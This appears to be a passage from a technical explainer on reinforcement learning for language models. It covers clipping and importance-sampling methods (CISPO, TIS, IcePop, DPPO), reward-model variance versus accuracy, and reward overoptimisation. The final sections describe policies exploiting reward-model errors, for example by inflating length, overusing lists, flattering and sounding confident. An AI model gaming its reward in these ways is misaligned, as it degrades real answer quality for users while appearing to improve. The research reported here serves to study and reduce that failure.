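The stop-gradient sg tells the program to treat the weight as a fixed number. The gradient is therefore the clipped weight times A · ∇log π, and it does not vanish when the ratio passes the limit. MiniMax's developers set only an upper limit. The table compares the multiplier on ∇log π in the two algorithms, with a CISPO limit of 2:

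| Ratio | Advantage | PPO, ε = 0.2 | CISPO, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1.3 | +1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −2 |

When MiniMax's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, CISPO matched DAPO's score on a competition test in half as many steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later family of models also trained with CISPO. CISPO's drawbacks are that it introduces a small bias and, unlike PPO, keeps changing a token's probability no matter how far that probability has already moved.

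### Asynchronous training

Reusing batches still leaves hardware idle. In synchronous training, the processors that generate text (samplers) wait while the others (learners) update the weights, and the learners wait for the longest completion in the batch. Asynchronous training reduces this idle time by running both groups in parallel, with the learners periodically sending new weights to the samplers, but the learners then train on outdated samples. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as a central problem in managing these systems.

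Developers usually limit the delay. ROLL Flash, a system described in *Part II* (2025), limits how many versions ahead the current policy may be of the one that started a completion. Ring-1T's developers end each round of generation after a fixed number of tokens. The updated policy then continues the unfinished completions, so one completion can contain tokens from several versions. The program discards completions that are still unfinished after too many rounds.

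A moderate delay does not always do much harm. *LlamaRL* (2025) calls the effect negligible once the program corrects for the delay, and *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple method for old data that matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) presents a design that overlaps generation and training while staying strictly on-policy, so it does not need old data.

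### Different probabilities from identical weights

Even with no delay, the samples are slightly off-policy. Samplers run software built for fast generation, such as vLLM, while learners run separate training software. The two use different numerical precision and add numbers in different orders, so they compute different probabilities from the same weights. In MiniMax-M1, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was initially about 0.9, and the reward failed to grow. Computing the last layer at higher precision raised the correlation to about 0.99 and allowed the reward to grow.

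The full ratio between the current policy and the sampler is therefore the product of two ratios. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training software computes 0.25 from the same weights, and several updates raise this to 0.30. The mismatch ratio k is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, the update ratio is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, and their product is 1.5. Many programs clip the update ratio as in PPO and correct for the mismatch separately.

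Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why k varies so much between tokens. If p is the training software's probability for a token, and its odds for that token are m times the sampler's odds, then:

k = p + (1 − p) · m

When the odds differ by a factor of 3, the ratio k is 2.98 for a token with p = 0.01 but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. Rare tokens therefore produce most of the extreme ratios. Large discrepancies are more common in mixture-of-experts models because a tiny numerical difference can make the router choose a different expert.

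Clipping the update ratio does not solve this and may make it worse. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, the gap between the two programs grew faster when token-level clipping was stronger. Clipping whole completions did not have this effect.

### Truncating or masking the mismatch

Multiplying each token's gradient by k corrects exactly, on average, for the choice of that token, but a few huge values can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) uses min(k, C) instead, often with C = 2, so a ratio of 1.25 stays the same and a ratio of 10 becomes 2. This reduces the noise but adds some bias. TIS is so similar in form to CISPO that *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses the CISPO update as its version of TIS. Lambert lists six major open-source libraries that have adopted TIS.

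IcePop, which the Ring-1T report introduced in October 2025, multiplies a token's gradient by k if k lies between 0.5 and 5, and discards the token otherwise. On Ring-mini-2.0, a smaller model with 16.8 billion parameters, IcePop improved the score on a competition mathematics test by more than 14% from a starting score of 63%, and finished ahead of TIS. In the full Ring-1T run, gradients and the mismatch grew rapidly under ordinary GRPO but not with IcePop. Another developer later used IcePop to train a text-recognition model (*HunyuanOCR-1.5*, 2026).

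IcePop uses a probability ratio to decide which tokens to mask, so it mainly masks rare ones. KPop, its 2026 successor, instead treats each token as a yes-or-no event (the sampler either picks it or does not) and discards the token if the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities for that event is too large.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained on grade-school mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests and three random seeds:

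| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Their own method (CIS) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

IcePop and KPop scored higher than training without correction on all three models, but the gains were clear only on the first. On the other two, all the methods scored within two points of each other. GSPO's best result was second place, and its worst was no improvement over the starting model.

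Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps k at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), which is about 3.3 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.02 for one with p = 0.99, so it removes less weight from rare tokens than TIS does. When they lowered TIS's cap to 1.13, so that it truncated about as many tokens as CIS, the average on the first model fell to 8.9, which suggests that which tokens a method truncates matters more than how many.

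Score centering, another 2026 method, removes a different error. The average of ∇log π is zero over the learner's own distribution, but not over the sampler's. If the learner gives token A 40% and the sampler gives it 50%, the average in the earlier two-token example is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Training would then raise A's probability even if A and B had the same positive advantage. Score centering subtracts this average from each token's gradient, computing it over only the sampler's most likely tokens to save memory. It can be combined with TIS, and Lambert says many leading labs quietly use it.

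### DPPO: limiting the probability that moves

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, changes what PPO's limit measures. Like PPO, it sets a token's gradient to zero only if the token has already moved in the direction of its advantage. The second condition is that a divergence D between the two policies exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest version of D is the change in the sampled token's probability:

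D = |π(y_t) − π_old(y_t)|

If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, which PPO would clip, but D is only 0.0099. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which PPO would allow, although D is 0.19. Qi and colleagues conclude that PPO restricts changes to rare tokens too much and changes to common ones too little.

The first half of that conclusion matters more in practice. Lambert lists a default threshold of 0.2 for DPPO, which would also allow the fall to 0.80. Changing a probability by up to 20% of its value never moves it by more than 0.2, so at these settings DPPO permits everything that PPO permits. Its main effect is to allow larger relative changes in the probabilities of rare tokens. Qi and colleagues found that removing PPO's limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning considerably faster.

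They tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a sound algorithm should approach a perfect score. DPPO did, but training collapsed with unlimited importance weights, and even sooner with CISPO's truncated weights. Fewer than about 0.5% of the updates seemed to cause the instability. These updates lowered the probability of a token in a bad completion by more than 0.5, and blocking them was enough to keep training stable.

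DPPO measures the change from the sampler's probabilities. When Qi and colleagues instead measured it from probabilities recomputed by the training software, a stable run collapsed. This result counts against the common practice of clipping the update ratio separately. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training computation by about 25%. In larger tests on mathematics, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and more stably than GRPO or CISPO.

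Two later papers point to remaining weaknesses. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that masks of this kind still use the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to using the same threshold throughout a completion, since an early change affects every later token. Its method tightens the threshold as drift accumulates.

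### Results with a learned reward model

The measured comparisons of GSPO, CISPO, TIS, IcePop and KPop above all come from tasks with checkable answers. MiniMax-M1's full training run also used CISPO with learned reward models, on about 25,000 general prompts. This shows that CISPO can work with learned reward models, but not that it works better than an alternative. Ring-1T's developers used IcePop only for the reasoning stage and ordinary GRPO for the general stage.

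Qi and colleagues tested DPPO directly against GRPO by training Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two public sets of open-ended prompts, with the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for both. DPPO raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO and reached a higher final score in each case. The trained Qwen model also won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, which is useful to know because a higher reward-model score does not by itself mean better answers.

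The algebra of ratios and the mismatch between programs do not depend on where the reward comes from, but the size of the problem probably does. In Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison, which used learned rewards and short answers, a simplified PPO without clipping did better than the full version. Small errors accumulate over fewer tokens in a short answer, so elaborate corrections may matter less for ordinary chat than for long reasoning.

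## What the optimiser needs from the reward model

The algorithms described so far optimise whatever scores they receive, so the result depends heavily on the reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better completion the higher score on a fixed set of comparisons.

A reward model's test accuracy doesn't fully measure two things that matter in training. The test completions usually come from other models, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Accuracy also depends only on which of two completions scores higher, but the size of the gap between scores determines the advantages and therefore the update.

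Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a second property, reward variance:

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²]

Both averages are over the policy's own completions to one prompt. The variance also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled completions, so it is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the completions the policy is likely to write. It therefore depends on both the policy and the reward model.

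### Same ranking, different spacing

Suppose that a prompt has three possible completions and that C is better than B, which is better than A. Reward model 1 scores them 0, 2.9 and 3, and reward model 2 scores them 0, 0.1 and 3. Both rank every pair correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. Their variances depend on which completions the policy writes:

| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C | Variance under model 1 | Variance under model 2 |
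|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 2.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.01, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.09 | 2.11 |

The first policy writes mostly A and B, which only model 1 separates clearly. The second writes mostly B and C, which only model 2 separates clearly.

To see why this affects learning, suppose that the policy has one adjustable logit for each completion. Raising the logit of completion y changes the average reward at this rate:

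slope for y = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared slopes. Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum can't be larger than the variance of the reward, Σ π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)², so low variance means a small gradient. For the first policy, the gradient's length is about 1.0 under model 1 and 0.05 under model 2, so at the same learning rate the first step is about 20 times smaller with model 2.

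### How variance limits the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues extend this argument to policies that write one token at a time. They prove a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the penalty coefficient β, the maximum length of a completion and the network. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the objective is nearly flat for some distance around the starting policy. A small initial gradient alone would not be enough to prove the result, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began.

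The bound applies to both the proxy reward, which is the learned score, and the gold reward, which is the better measure of quality that the learned score stands in for. It leads to two further results. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can produce arbitrarily slow progress if its scores all fall in a narrow band, while a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can produce fast progress if it scores one good completion much higher than the rest. Second, a reward model that works well for one policy can produce very slow progress for another, as in the table above.

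Accuracy can still be useful despite these results. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. Accuracy is all that matters for best-of-n selection, which samples n completions and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the ranking affects that choice. A perfectly accurate model is therefore always optimal for best-of-n selection.

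The theory assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The two further results also assume a policy with a separate logit for every completion, like the one in the example, so learning about one completion does not generalise to similar ones. *MMR1* (2025) complements the theory by proving that the expected improvement per REINFORCE step is at least proportional to the reward variance.

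### Experiments with accuracy and variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a gold reward they could compute, so they replaced human judgment with ArmoRM, a strong public reward model. The policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose completions came from the policy. The other completions came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves every ranking of completions for the same prompt but removes most of the separation between scores on those prompts.

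| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy completions | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

All scores were first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and completions together, so a variance of 0.26 means that only about a quarter of ArmoRM's total variance is between completions to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and a per-prompt baseline removes it.

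The first and third rows show how a fixed test set can mislead. On UltraFeedback's completions, the model trained on none of the policy's completions looks much better than the one trained only on them, but it does worse on the completions that the policy writes.

In RLOO training, the compressed version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first third of training, optimising a learned reward model even raised the gold reward faster than optimising the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the accurate models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

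After the first sixth of training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's completions had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to optimise against, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. In three variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was only 0.26 to 0.41.

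A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. The table gives the increase in gold reward, with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, in brackets:

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
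| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

Each of the first three policies gained most from a different reward model. The last two policies gained most from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but the differences in the last row are within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' completions and never produced the largest gain in gold reward. High variance makes the policy change quickly, and accuracy determines whether the changes are useful.

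### What benchmark scores predict

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder accuracy test, *RewardBench 2*, and checked how well its scores predict reward models' performance in use. It has 1,865 prompts on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct completion above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and also tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

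The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 completions per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The benchmark score correlated with the average quality of the picks at 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on similar data scored 60.3.

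| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts, decent accuracy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts, poor accuracy | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

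(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests.)

Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to poor results after PPO. But above a score of about 50, higher scores brought no gain, and the three reward models with the highest scores barely improved the policy. These three were built on a different fine-tuned model from the policy, although both came from the same pretrained Llama model. Lowering β did not close the gap.

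In the best-of-16 column, the three Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among completions from the same model that PPO started from. Their weakness therefore probably lies in something that selection doesn't test, such as the spacing of their scores or their judgment of text that the policy writes only after some training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the top model. Their PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show a collapse late in training.

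Later work also found that a reward model's benchmark score can fail to predict how well it trains a policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. Larger reward models did better. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgment before scoring and had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with one of them, but when it was trained with the other, its reward kept rising while its test results collapsed.

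*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors in a reward model do harm. An error on a completion that the policy almost never writes has little effect at first. An error also matters little if the completion still scores below the policy's average, because training makes that completion rarer anyway. Some errors even help. In the three-completion example, training against model 1 pushes up the first policy's logit for B about 46 times as strongly as its logit for C, mainly because the policy writes B far more often. Shang and colleagues prove that such a policy can get stuck on a mediocre completion for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that completion a low score, training can go straight to the best one.

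They used this to design a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected completion scores below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. As of 2026, a short training run with the intended policy is a safer guide than any of these measures.

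### Centring and scaling the scores

Reward models differ in their zero points and scales, so training code usually standardises the scores. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations subtract a mean from each score and divide by a standard deviation. Razin and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation once, from 5,000 completions by the starting policy, and kept them fixed.

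The best policy depends on the scale of the scores relative to β, so standardising the scores gives a particular β roughly the same effect with different reward models. Some programs also clip extreme scores so that a few of them cannot dominate an update. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that scaling alone made little difference to PPO and recommended controlling instability at the level of the reward.

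Multiplying every score by a constant does not fix low variance, because it enlarges the sampling noise by the same factor as the gradient. Razin and colleagues tried this in early experiments and saw the same trends as without the scaling.

### When the scores differ only by noise

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so multiplying all of a prompt's scores by 0.001 leaves the advantages unchanged. This division would therefore almost completely undo the compression in Razin and colleagues' sixth reward model. But it also magnifies noise when the completions are about equally good, as in the earlier example of four nearly equal scores.

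*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error to describe what happens when each prompt's scores are divided by their standard deviation. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 0.05 for another, real differences in quality account for about 99% of the variance in the first prompt's scores but only 20% in the second's. The second prompt's scores have about one-eightieth of the first's variance before the division, but the division makes both prompts count equally, even though the second supplies mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the gradient estimate after this division is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

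The effect appears in training with a learned reward model. When *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* removed the division from GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its answers became slightly more varied. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

Rewards that are fractions can cause similar trouble. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines, as an alternative to its own method, a reward equal to the share of people who named the recommended item. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if one completion in a group of eight earns 1/40 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One run with this reward and GRPO's scaling diverged, but another model trained well once the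 researchers controlled length, and the division helped in that case. The paper's own method uses a reward of 0 or 1, which limits the effect of the division. For noisy learned scores, it is safer to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does.

### Unfinished completions

Training programs limit the length of completions, so some stop in the middle of a sentence. The reward model cannot score these reliably because it was trained on finished completions, using only the number it produced at the final token, a special marker that ends the text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reports the numbers at other positions for one short summary. The finished summary scored 0.65, while the numbers at its first few words ranged from about −4 to −7. Training did not use those earlier numbers, so using one as the score would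 add an arbitrary reward.

Huang and colleagues therefore give every completion without an end marker a fixed score of −1. Lambert also recommends replacing the reward model's score with a penalty in these cases. The penalty also teaches the policy to finish within the limit, but only if it is lower than the score a finished answer would get. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, −1 could be a good score from one model and a terrible one from another. Even if the scores were standardised and followed a bell curve, about 16% of finished answers would score below −1. On prompts where most answers score that low, the policy could gain by never finishing.

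A mistake in supervised fine-tuning can also cause the end marker to be missing. Training code adds padding tokens to short texts to make them equally long, and it excludes these tokens from the loss. If the end marker is also used as the padding token, the model never learns to produce it. Huang and colleagues found that such models often keep writing without stopping, and they recommend a separate padding token.

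## Overoptimisation: when the score rises and quality falls

An accurate reward model whose scores are spread widely enough to train a policy can still misjudge some completions. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring completions more common, whether their scores reflect quality or an error. At first, quality usually rises with the score, but with enough training against the same reward model, gold reward can start to fall as proxy reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

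### Lucky scores and unfamiliar text

Even purely random errors cause some trouble. Suppose that the quality of completions to a prompt follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. A completion with a high score is then probably good, but probably lucky too:

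expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A completion that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected error. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the completion's expected quality would be 2.4.

Errors of this kind make the score too optimistic but don't make quality fall, because a completion that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 3. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude that the decline they observed must have another cause, and they mainly blame the change in what the policy writes. As training moves the policy away from the completions in the reward model's training data, the link between score and quality weakens.

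Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Suppose all the completions in the comparisons have between 50 and 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better. A reward model can fit these data by learning that longer is better, since the data don't show where that rule stops holding. A policy trained on its scores may then write 800 words where 150 would do, and receive a higher score. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments, even when people would have preferred short ones.

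### Common forms

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured several such habits. They trained one policy to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons of summaries. The policy's summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they shared with the original post. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, so training had greatly amplified a weak preference for length.

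After a policy was trained to be a helpful assistant, roughly 50% of its completions were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected completions in its comparison data. The direction of the drift depends on the reward. When the reward measured whether a summary agreed with its source, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

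Some of these habits start with the labellers. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that tired or confused labellers may fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. Labellers can also introduce flattery, if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. They could plausibly favour a confident tone too, because someone who can't check a claim may judge it by how sure it sounds.

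### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human judgments is expensive, because the differences are often small and researchers need measurements at many points in each run. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the higher-scoring completion as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.

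They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO (without a KL penalty in most runs) or best-of-n sampling, and measured the result with the gold model. Because the gold model had also supplied the labels, any gap between the two scores came from the proxy's failure to learn what the gold model rewards.

### Best-of-n sampling and its KL cost

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n completions without changing the policy's weights. But the returned completions have a different distribution from the policy's own, so there is still a KL divergence between the two.

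To calculate it, let u be the share of the policy's completions that score lower than a given one. For a single random completion, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability of ending up near a given u changes by a factor of n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, and for the best of n the average of log u is −1/n:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

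| n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

At large n, each extra nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The formula assumes that no two completions tie, and Eisenstein and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. For example, if a policy always writes the same completion, best-of-n returns it too, so the true divergence is zero.

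### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe how gold reward changes with distance from the initial policy. They measure distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy:

R_bon(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

The first formula is for best-of-n sampling and the second is for reinforcement learning. The α and β values are fitted to the measurements. These β values are unrelated to the penalty coefficient, also written β, which was zero in most of the runs.

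For reinforcement learning with α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, the gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

α_RL − β_RL − β_RL · log d = 0

This gives log d = 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5, so d is 4.48 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. The gain falls back to zero at log d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, or about 148 nats. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
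|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.17 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 14.14 | −0.84 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Stopping at half or twice the best KL divergence loses less than 8% of the maximum gain, so a developer only needs to know roughly where the peak is.

Larger reward models had a lower β_RL, while α_RL hardly changed. In the example, lowering β_RL from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raise the maximum gain from 1.79 to 3.09. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started better, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

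Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, so distances are not comparable between the two methods.

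The gold reward model also leaves out the errors of real labellers, who sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. No proxy trained on their choices can correct for these errors. Leo Gao wrote in an online summary that such mismatches between labels and intent plausibly account for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality rises and then falls in these methods in a similar way.

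### Why the KL penalty survived

Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the standard KL penalty and found that the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the penalised policies had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward.

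In the online discussion, a reader was surprised that the penalised and unpenalised policies could have different proxy rewards but the same gold reward. One of the researchers guessed that this happened because a penalised run needs more training steps to reach the same distance. The researchers were less confident in this result than in their others. It had also appeared in other environments, but not with some other training settings.

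There are still good reasons to use a penalty. Ordinary RLHF has no gold reward model to show when to stop, and a penalty automatically limits how far the policy moves. Experiments by Ziegler and colleagues showed that it also keeps the text readable, and it works well with other remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends including it because a policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

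The penalty can't correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximises the same flawed score, only within a smaller region.

### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy can use M comparisons to choose among the responses, but it must stay within K nats of a reference policy that has no information about the rewards. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in gold reward then has a ceiling:

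gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The ceiling is the lower of two limits, one set by the budget and the other by the data. A budget of K nats allows roughly the best choice out of e^K samples, which for a bell curve is about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give the policy no information about other responses.

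Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is close to 1 and the KL budget is large enough, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.45σ, and a million allow 5.39σ. A hundredfold increase in data therefore raises the ceiling by only about a fifth, and reaching the higher ceiling would also require a KL budget of about 14.5 nats instead of 10. The ceiling rises faster when fewer responses are relevant. At p = 0.01, the same increase in data raises it by 37%.

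The ceiling flattens as K grows but never falls. In this setting, a reward model could avoid overoptimisation by scoring every response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average score would then always equal the average gold reward, so raising one would raise the other. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore depends on reward models that predict gold reward less accurately than their data allow, for example by applying a rule about length where it no longer holds.

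To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and used a small Qwen model to generate 600 responses to each. The gold model compared the responses to each prompt in 300 separate pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

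For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the predicted form, √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. When the labels contained noise, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. The data are therefore strong evidence that peak reward grows slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

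The tests used best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights sampled responses by the exponential of their scores to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Neither method trains the policy by gradient updates, and both can select only from responses sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can produce much stranger text, which a reward model may score less accurately. The figure for a million comparisons is also an extrapolation beyond the range of the experiment.

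### Averaging several reward models

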